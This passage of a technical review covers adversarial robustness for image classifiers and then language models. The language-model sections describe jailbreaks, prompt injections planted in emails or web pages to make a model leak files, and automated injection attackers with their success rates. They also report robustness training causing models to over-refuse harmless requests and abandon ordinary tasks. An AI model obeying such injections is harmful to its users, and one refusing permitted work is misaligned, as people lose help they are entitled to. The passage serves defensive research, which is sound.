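In one set of tests, networks trained on ImageNet had to classify ImageNet photographs with added snow, frost and other corruptions. In the best case, the new algorithms beat the baseline methods by 30 percentage points. Learning a generator requires images of the condition, which ordinary and adversarial training do not use, so part of the gain may come from the additional data. Robey and colleagues also combined two models to train for two changes at once, and a model learned on one dataset helped on others.

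### Perturbation sets learned from pairs of images

The generators in that study learned from separate collections of images. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, used pairs instead, each consisting of an image and a perturbed version of it, such as the same scene under different lighting. Their generator g takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces a perturbed image. The perturbation set is

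$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x)\;:\;\|z\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The limit ε now applies to the code, so two images in the set can differ greatly in their pixels. PGD can search the codes instead of the pixels, so adversarial training works as before. Randomized smoothing also works, with noise added to the code.

A learned perturbation set might not match the real perturbations, so Wong and Kolter defined two measures of its quality. The first is how closely the best code can reproduce a real perturbed image, which matters for training on worst cases. The second is how likely random codes are to produce images like the real ones, which matters for data augmentation. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each pair of original and perturbed images into a code and rebuild the perturbed image from it. They proved that it does well on both measures if its training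 loss is low enough, but acknowledge that autoencoders may not reach the theoretical limits in practice.

The first measure does not penalise unrealistic images, so a generator that could produce every possible image would score perfectly on it but be useless for training. The second measure discourages such a generator only on average, so a generator that scores well may still produce some unrealistic images, which an attack could find.

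### The shear experiment

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, directly tested what knowledge of a perturbation is worth. They trained a generator to shear MNIST digits, which slants them sideways, and compared four ways of training a small fully connected classifier. Only one of them, MDA, used knowledge of the shear. Another, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features that predict the label equally well in different sets of training data.

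They also verified the classifiers. Joining the generator to the classifier gives a single network whose input is the latent code, so a proof for every code up to a size δ covers every image the generator can produce from those codes. The difficulty is that the generator ends with 784 sigmoids, S-shaped functions that keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, and most verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces. The new program therefore works in rounds:

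1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and ask the verifier Marabou for a counterexample. If none exists, the classifier is safe.
2. If Marabou finds one, check it against the real sigmoids. If it fits them, the classifier is unsafe.
3. If it does not fit, add bounds with two straight pieces that touch the real curve and exclude the false counterexample, then ask again.

The certified columns in the table give the share of 500 correctly classified test images that the program proved safe, so they don't measure certified accuracy over the whole test set.

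| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under learned shear | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Training with knowledge of the shear raised accuracy under shear by 17 points over PGD training and 25 points over ordinary training, and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. PGD training helped a little even though it used the wrong perturbation. Invariant risk minimisation almost matched PGD training in accuracy under shear, but the program could certify only half as many images for it at δ = 0.1, so accuracy on altered images can be a poor guide to robustness.

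The experiment is small, with one transformation, one classifier design and 500 certified images per network. The proofs cover targeted robustness, so they usually rule out one particular wrong class instead of all of them. The accuracies under shear were measured on a generator's imitations of shear, and MDA had trained on such imitations. For real shear, a designer could use the formula instead of a generator.

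Knowledge of a perturbation is worth less when ordinary training already makes the network robust to it. With an ordinary MNIST classifier and δ = 0.5, Wu and colleagues could certify 89 of 100 images against changes in brightness, but none against shear. On CIFAR-10 they certified 94 against blur and 11 against fog. The settings for different perturbations have no common scale, so these numbers are only a rough guide to which perturbations need special training.

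A certificate of this kind is only as good as the generator. But when verification fails, a person can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier misclassified a realistic image or the generator produced an unrealistic one.

### Protection against the wrong kind of change

Another measure of size is the total change, or ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to turn four black pixels white. The usual limit on the largest change to any value, 8/255, allows a total change of about 96 but cannot turn a black pixel white, so each limit allows perturbations that the other excludes.

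Two linear classifiers show why protection against perturbations limited by one measure may not carry over to those limited by another. The first uses a single input value with a weight of 1, and the second adds up 100 values, each with a weight of 0.1. Suppose both have a margin of 0.5. Shifting every value by 0.1 can lower the first margin by 0.1 and the second by 1. Concentrating a total change of 1 on one value can lower the first margin by 1 and the second by 0.1. The first classifier therefore withstands only the small shift to every value, while the second withstands only the large change to one value.

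The same thing happens in deep networks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, then attacked it in four ways. These included StAdv, which bends the image by moving pixels slightly, and ReColor, which alters its colours.

| Attack | Accuracy |
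|---|---|
| None | 91.17% |
| Euclidean length 0.5 (used in training) | 69.70% |
| ReColor | 44.94% |
| Largest change 8/255 | 28.41% |
| StAdv | 2.08% |
| Worst of the four for each image | 1.24% |

The last row is the union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a list. It cannot exceed the network's lowest accuracy under any single attack. This network was nearly 70% accurate under the attack its designers expected but had almost no protection against the full list.

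Published robustness scores have the same weakness, because leaderboards normally test only one measure of perturbation size. Talluri tested ten models from RobustBench under several measures. Accuracy averaged over the measures was 12.3 points lower than the usual single score, and accuracy under the worst measure was 23.5 points lower. For models trained against attacks limited by the largest change to any single input value, attacks limited by total change consistently did the most damage.

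### Training for several kinds at once

The obvious remedy is to train against every perturbation on the list. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this, both of which attack each training image with every perturbation. The AVG objective averages the losses, while the MAX objective uses only the highest. In 2020, Maini and colleagues combined several measures of perturbation size in a single attack called multi steepest descent (MSD), which computes a step for each measure and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

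On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues compared AVG and MAX with a method that needs less computation and picks one attack at random for each batch of images. All three methods used the four attacks in the previous table for training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over attacks | Union accuracy | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean attack only | 91.17% | 36.28% | 1.24% | 8.7 |
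| One random attack per batch | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.2 |
| AVG | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.6 |
| MAX | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |

Training on all four attacks raised union accuracy from about 1% to between 30% and 37% and lowered clean accuracy by three to seven points. AVG took about four times as long as random selection and gained almost nothing. MAX had the best union accuracy because it concentrates on whichever attack is currently most harmful, but it took seven times as long as training against one attack.

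Researchers have since looked for better compromises. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) trains one network against total change and another against the largest change, then finds a curved path between their weights along which networks still work well. Networks at different points on the path have different strengths. The method takes versions of a few important layers from four of these points, and a small router inside the final network chooses a version for each image. The earlier method ERMC uses a single network from such a path.

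The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-100, the limits are 12 on total change, 0.5 on Euclidean length and 8/255 on largest change. For ImageNet-100, they are 75, 2 and 4/255.

| Data | Method | Clean | Total change | Euclidean | Largest change | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% | 15.21% |
| | ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% | 15.86% |
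| | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.90% | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% | 35.84% |
| | ERMC | 67.22% | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% | 37.52% |
| | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

Using five of these layers instead of three raised union accuracy to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100. In every row, union accuracy is within about three points of accuracy under the largest-change attack, so the network correctly classifies most images that survive that attack under the others too. *S2O* (2026), which uses a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of limits.

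The router gives attackers a new target. Zhang and Wang designed an attack that steers an image to the layers specialised for total change and makes those layers fail, while limiting the largest change to the image. Accuracy under this attack was 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100, lower than the union accuracies in the table. If these figures describe the network as a whole, its true union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most 14.58%, below the measured results of both older methods. Allowing more specialised layers raised accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test, but lowered accuracy under the new attack to 9.74% on CIFAR-100 and 15.67% on ImageNet-100.

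### Perturbations that nobody foresaw

Training on a list does not help with attacks that are missing from it. In 2022, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, proposed a penalty called variation regularisation. For each image, it measures how far apart two perturbed versions can push the network's scores h. The training loss is

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',\,x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2$$

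The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss, and the second is the variation. The extra loss from a larger, unforeseen perturbation set is provably at most a constant times the variation over that larger set. The designer cannot measure this variation, but it may increase predictably with the variation over the known set.

In the small network at (1, 0.5), the score ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 when ε = 0.3, a variation of 1.2. When ε = 0.45, it ranges from 0.1 to 1.9, a variation of 1.8. The perturbation limit and the variation both grow by half, so reducing the variation at the smaller limit also reduces it at the larger one.

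Dai and colleagues measured both variations on 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each training perturbation. Doubling the limit on the largest change from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. Expanding a set with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 to include largest changes of 8/255 multiplied it by up to 16. Changing every value by 8/255 falls far outside the original Euclidean set, so training on that set gives little control over such a change. These observed ratios are not guaranteed to hold for other networks.

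The table shows the effect on ResNet-18. The union includes the training perturbation, larger perturbations of both kinds (12/255 and a Euclidean length of 1), StAdv and ReColor.

| Training perturbation | Variation penalty | Clean | Training perturbation accuracy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length 0.5 | No | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.33% |
| | Yes | 85.21% | 67.38% | 11.77% |
| Largest change 8/255 | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 2.48% |
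| | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 12.59% |

The penalty preserved accuracy under the known attack and improved union accuracy, but the network still misclassified nearly nine in ten images under at least one attack. When used with training against the largest change, the penalty also lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2021, is instead meant to cover every change that people would barely notice. It limits perturbations by LPIPS, a distance between the internal values that another network computes for two images. The table gives results for ResNet-50 with two LPIPS limits, with and without the variation penalty. The union includes changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, changes of Euclidean length up to 1, StAdv and ReColor. The last column gives accuracy under a strong attack limited to an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

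| LPIPS limit in training | Variation penalty | Clean | Union | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 86.6% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 85.1% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | No | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | Yes | 72.5% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

Perceptual training alone protected against the whole list only at the larger limit, where clean accuracy was 15 points lower. Adding the penalty at the smaller limit gave most of that union accuracy and kept clean accuracy at 85.1%. Dai and colleagues question whether these attacks are unforeseen, since the LPIPS set already contains a large part of them.

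### Adding attacks as they appear

A designer can also wait for new attacks and update the network each time, a strategy called continual robust training. The 2025 study by Dai and colleagues began with the Euclidean attack and added first StAdv, then the largest-change attack and finally ReColor. The network trained for 100 passes at the start and ten more after each new attack.

Updating the network on only the newest attack made it less robust to the earlier ones. Training on StAdv lowered accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. Training on the largest-change attack then lowered accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%.

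To reduce this forgetting, they penalised the greatest distance an attack can move the network's scores from their values on the clean image. The penalty resembles TRADES but uses the Euclidean distance between scores instead of the divergence between probabilities. It is based on a proof that the losses under two attacks can differ by at most a constant times the sum of the distances the two attacks can move the scores, plus a sampling error. But until the new attack appears, training can reduce only one of those distances. With the penalty, the two drops shrank to 7.6 and 14.2 points.

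The next table shows the network after all four attacks. "Sampling" means choosing one known attack per batch, favoring those that currently cause higher losses. "Worst attack" means applying the MAX objective to all known attacks.

| Update method | Clean | Union | Last update (hours) | All training (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.41% | 2.49% | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.45% | 19.20% | 4.2 | 27.9 |
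| Sampling | 86.64% | 29.44% | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Sampling, with penalty | 87.62% | 34.92% | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Worst attack | 83.64% | 36.02% | 8.5 | 26.8 |

Revisiting old attacks matters more than the penalty. Sampling with the penalty took about as long in total as updating on the worst attack, and had slightly lower union accuracy but higher clean accuracy. Its main advantage is a faster response, since its last update took under half as long. Training from scratch with MAX reached 37.44% in 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than updating.

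The penalty also helped against attacks the network had not yet been trained on. When the network had trained only on the Euclidean attack, a strong penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2% to 48%. But the StAdv and ReColor tests used only 20 gradient steps, too few to rule out gradient masking. A separate test used 12 kinds of attack, including artificial snow, changes to individual pixels and a kaleidoscope pattern. Networks trained on one attack without a penalty had union accuracies of 0.1% and 1.3%. The best result with any penalty was 8.4%, from one that used random noise, but noise penalties often did harm in later updates.

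### The wrong ε

A designer may choose the right kind of perturbation but the wrong size. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at five maximum perturbation sizes and tested each network at all five, using 20-step PGD.

| Training limit | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
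| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Underestimating the size of an attack reduces accuracy under attack more than overestimating it does. Against an attack of 8/255, a network trained for 2/255 is 14.4 points less accurate than one trained for 8/255. Against an attack of 2/255, the network trained for 8/255 is only 3.5 points less accurate than the one trained for 2/255. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is also seven points lower. If all errors count equally and every attack has size 8/255, training for 8/255 gives fewer errors than training for 2/255 only when attackers alter more than about a third of the images. That share is lower if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones.

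Hou and Liu avoided choosing one limit by building a network that takes ε as a second input. An added module uses ε to rescale and shift the signals between layers, which increases the number of weights by 4.6%. Training draws a different ε each time, with extra probability on zero. After training, the user enters the ε they expect.

| ε given to the network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
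|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true value | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| Always 0 | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% |
| Always 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |

Given the true ε, this single network nearly matches or beats the best of the five separate networks in every column. But a defender does not know the attacker's ε, and Hou and Liu leave that case to future work. The last row, where the network is always given 8/255, is therefore the fairer comparison. There it still beats the network trained only for 8/255 by two to four points in every column, so training on a range of sizes helps even when the actual size is unknown.

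The method works less well on Tiny ImageNet with a larger network. Accuracy at 8/255 was 21.82% with the true ε, compared with 39.61% for the network trained for that limit.

### Learning when the perturbation set is unknown

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) examines what a program can learn if it has no description of the perturbation set but can interact with an attacker. In the simplest case the attacker is perfect. Given a classifier and a labelled example, it either returns a perturbation that causes an error or confirms that none exists.

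They proved that a family of classifiers is robustly learnable in this setting exactly when it is online learnable. A family is online learnable if some program, correcting itself after each mistake, makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence of examples that some classifier in the family labels correctly. The smallest such number is the family's Littlestone dimension.

For example, suppose a classifier labels whole numbers from 1 to 1,023 as low or high, depending on an unknown cutoff with 1,024 possible values. An opponent who always asks about the middle of the remaining range can force ten mistakes but no more, because each one halves the possibilities. If the inputs can be any real number, the opponent can keep halving forever, so the dimension is infinite. Ordinary learning from random examples is easy in both cases, so robustness to an unknown set is a strictly harder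 goal.

The simplest learning method, which resembles retraining on counterexamples, corrects the classifier after each successful attack until no attack on the training examples succeeds. If some classifier in the family withstands every perturbation, the number of corrections cannot exceed the family's Littlestone dimension. The number of training examples needed is roughly proportional to this dimension, and the number of calls to the attacker is roughly proportional to its square.

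For neural networks, these limits are too large to be useful. A network with real-valued weights can represent the cutoffs in the example, so its dimension is infinite. Computers store weights with limited precision, which makes the dimension finite. But ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and at 32 bits each, counting the possible networks gives a limit of about 360 million corrections.

Real attacks such as PGD can miss perturbations that cause errors. When the attacker is imperfect, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee a low error rate only against future attacks from the same attacker, and only if it does not adapt. They note that no such guarantee is known for ordinary adversarial training.

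Attackers adapt to deployed systems, as when users invent new ways around a language model's safeguards. One analysis of this case considers a program that receives each successful attack with its correct label and updates its classifier. If some classifier in the family withstands all the attacks, the Littlestone dimension again limits how many succeed against the program. Continual robust training also updates a classifier in response to new attacks, but without this guarantee.

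Even a perfect attacker requires prior knowledge, because someone has to program it with the perturbation set. The practical benefit of using an attacker is that the same training method works for many sets. To cover several at once, a designer only has to call each attacker in turn. If the system learns from a live attacker instead, nobody has to specify the set in advance, but attacks have to succeed before the system can learn from them.

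## Do these methods carry over to language models?

Adversarial training carries over to language models in an altered form, and at least one developer uses it on commercial models, but proofs of robustness hardly carry over. A language model reads a text and generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

A token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel value can be raised by 1/255, so an attack on text has to search among discrete options. An attacker who can append 20 tokens to a prompt, choosing each from a list of 32,000, has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations.

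Changes in wording also have no natural size limit. Adding the word "not" to a request changes only a few characters but can reverse its meaning, while translating the request into another language changes almost every character and keeps the meaning.

The desired output of a language model here is a behaviour, such as declining to help with a crime, and many different responses count as declining. Researchers therefore usually use another language model to judge each response. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge classifies as successful. A model that refused every request would resist all attempts to extract harmful answers, so tests also have to measure usefulness.

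### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model break its safety rules, for example by presenting a harmful request as role play. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. The attacker hopes the model will follow them and, for example, send private files to a stranger.

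*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents call for different responses. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but refusing whenever a document contains a hidden instruction would leave the user's task unfinished. The model has to ignore the instruction and still use the rest of the document.

### Continuous adversarial training

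The direct way to train against jailbreaks is to search for a prompt that works, then train the model to refuse it. Doing this for every harmful request in every round takes a great deal of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) avoided this search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding vector, and these numbers can change by any amount. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses gradients to perturb the vectors instead of the words, which takes orders of magnitude less computation.

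Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give an objective equivalent to

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta^*)-\ln p_\theta(r\mid e(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

Here x is a harmful request, e(x) is its list of embedding vectors, h is a harmful response and r is a safe one. The perturbation δ* makes h as likely as possible while moving each token's vector by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. In practice, PGD searches for it. The last term keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary questions u with good answers v, and α sets the balance.

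Suppose the model under attack gives the harmful response a probability of 0.02 and the safe one 0.01. The first bracket is then ln 2, or 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.001 and 0.1, the bracket falls to −4.6. It could fall without limit, so both studies cut off the loss at a threshold to avoid over-optimising it.

Later experiments use two variants. CAPO, from the same 2024 paper, needs no ordinary questions because its loss compares the model with its original version. MixAT, from 2025, combines perturbed vectors with actual jailbreak prompts.

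Most perturbed vectors do not correspond to any token, so an attacker could never type them. The perturbation set stands in for the set of possible rewordings, which nobody can fully specify. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on perturbed vectors can still protect a model against attacks that use real text.

### A theory and a proposed penalty

To explain why this works, Fu and Wang analysed a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer of linear attention. Its input is a series of N worked examples followed by a query, and it has to predict the query's numerical label. Training perturbs the examples' embedding vectors by up to ε. The attacker instead alters the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each, much as a jailbreak might append text to a prompt. For a slightly modified training objective, they proved that the error under attack is at most

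$$C_1\,\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+C_2$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and the σᵢ are the stretch factors (singular values) of the matrix that produces the embedding vectors. If the stretch factors stay the same, a larger ε in training lowers the bound on the error from attacks on the original inputs.

The bound also favours even stretch factors. With ε = 1 and factors of 2 and 0.5, the sum divided by the denominator is about 15. With two factors of 1.25, which have the same average, it is 1.4. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the CAT objective:

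$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where σ̄ is the average factor. The penalty in Parseval networks similarly evens out stretch factors, but it pulls them towards 1 rather than towards their own average.

The theory is suggestive at best for real language models. It concerns regression, C₂ does not shrink as ε grows, and training also changes the stretch factors. In addition, a smaller bound on the error does not guarantee a smaller error.

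Fu and Wang tested the penalty on six models with about 2 to 8 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests. Four of their six attacks append a computed string of tokens, and two reword the request. The table shows the average success rate across the six attacks. Usefulness is how often a judge preferred a model's answers to ordinary questions over those of an older reference model.

| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | CAT with penalty | Usefulness: original | CAT | CAT with penalty |
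|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT made every model much harder to jailbreak but also much less useful. Mistral's usefulness fell from 91% to 16%. The penalty restored some usefulness to Vicuna and Mistral and made Llama-2 and Qwen more robust, but Llama-3.1 and Gemma did worse on both measures, in some cases only slightly.

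The improvements may not come from the penalty. Fu and Wang set α to 0.5 for plain CAT but only 0.1 when they added the penalty, so the models with the penalty trained with much less emphasis on refusing harmful requests. That alone could explain the gains in usefulness. When they varied β between 0.2 and 1, the results followed no clear trend.

The success rates are also averages over five attempts with each prompt, so an attacker who needs only one of the five to work would succeed at least that often.

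### Giving harder examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all attacked examples, so a few severe failures can disappear among many easy successes. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which keeps the same attacks but gives more weight to examples with a high loss. Their objective minimises the worst weighted average loss among all weightings that stay close to equal. They show that this amounts to minimising

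$$\lambda b+(\lambda+\kappa)\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]$$

over both the model's weights and λ ≥ 0. L is the loss on one attacked example, b limits how far the weighting can depart from equal, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Each example's influence on training is proportional to e^(L/(λ+κ)), where L is its loss. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. The example with a loss of 3 gets 29% of the weight when λ + κ is 10, which is close to an equal share, and 71% when λ + κ is 1.

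Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 40 harmful requests, which they asked directly, with human-written jailbreaks, and with two kinds of automated attack. The table shows average success rates. WARDEN either learns λ gradually along with the model's weights or solves for the best λ at every step. The last column gives the share of 40 simple, harmless queries the model handled properly, in the same order.

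| Model and base method | No defence | Base method | Learned λ | Solved λ | Harmless queries: base, learned, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 85.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 90%, 100%, 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 85.6% | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 97.5%, 55%, 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100%, 95%, 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 85.0% | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 97.5%, 95%, 95% |
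| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 11.3% | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5%, 97.5%, 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 5.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 100%, 65%, 100% |

WARDEN lowered the attack success rate in every row. The largest drop was for Mistral with CAPO, where the base method had left the most failures. CAT by itself made almost no difference on the two Llama models, which already resisted most attacks.

Some of the added robustness came from refusing too much. Zephyr with CAPO and a solved λ answered fewer than half of the harmless queries, down from 97.5%. Its scores on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than three points each, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

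Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of setting λ, the multiplier for the limit b. On Mistral with CAPO, the average success rate was 53.6% with λ fixed at 5, 36.9% with λ learned from a starting value of 5, and 20.6% with λ solved for during training. The fixed value did worse than no reweighting. These results support adjusting λ, but the solved λ quickly moved to smaller values, so a smaller fixed value might have narrowed the gap.

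With 40 requests, each one changes a single attack's rate by 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues also warn that emphasising hard examples from known attacks does not guarantee protection against very different ones.

### Training against generated prompt injections

Training against attacks on real text is practical if another model can write them in bulk. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a July post, describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red trained alongside a group of defending models. It earned a reward for causing a failure, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Each scenario specified where GPT-Red could place text, such as a web page banner or the body of an email, but not what the text could say.

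OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time, and reported these results:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of that model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.
- On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.
- One kind of attack, which imitates a model's own reasoning, had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. It succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

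OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and checked that the model had not started refusing legitimate requests.

The 0.05% figure is the weakest evidence of general robustness because the test used the same attacker as the training. The benchmark result is more informative, but successive models differ in many ways besides this training. A sixfold drop could also be a fall from 30% to 5% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, so it does not show how common failures still are.

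GPT-Red is at least a strong attacker. In scenarios not used in its training, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

### When more attacks give less protection

A large collection of successful attacks can contain little variety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies. Zorz later reported evidence that this repetition weakens training (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, November 2026).

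The evidence comes from He and colleagues, who compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small model. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful injections and tested both copies on different tasks with three new attacks. The strongest new attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set 47.5% of the time and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set 27.5% of the time.

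They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second way of retraining, in which the model imitates the actions it took before the injection was added. The table gives the success rate of the strongest new attack in each case. PIPETTE is their own attacker.

| Model | Retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
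| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave worse protection in three of the four cases, but the test had only 40 tasks. As Zorz points out, the gap in the first row is between 19 hijacked tasks and 11, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The other three gaps between RL-Hammer and PISmith are one or two tasks each. The results therefore show that adding attacks doesn't always improve protection, but they are weak evidence that it usually makes protection worse. PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen, and gave the best protection every time.

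He and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to variety. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. To measure variety of strategy, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack works without reference to its particular task. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from another source. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's stopped rising early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6.

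PIPETTE uses the same kind of score to reward new strategies. A successful attack earns an extra 1 − E, where E is how well the strategies found so far explain it, and a failed attack earns nothing extra. If both succeed, a copy of a known trick with E = 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, while a new trick with E = 0.2 earns an extra 0.8. The collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled them, so variety may not account for the whole improvement.

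GPT-Red's training addresses the same problem by having its opponents learn during training, so an attack stopped earning rewards once they could resist it. PISmith and RL-Hammer attacked a fixed model, so one good attack kept earning rewards. OpenAI says that training against learning opponents forced GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, although the results above measure success rather than diversity.

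Retraining can also make a model abandon legitimate tasks. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. PIPETTE's full training method teaches the model to check that each planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards individual tokens that become more likely when the model is told which instruction to ignore. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

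On average, prewritten attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against both small models trained this way. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 attempts did better. The stronger of two such attackers succeeded on 2.5% of the 40 tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and 10% for GPT-OSS-20B, down from 17.5%, 70% and 92.5%. A small model wrote these attacks without instructions tailored to the defence, so a more capable attacker might succeed more often.

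### Testing whole models

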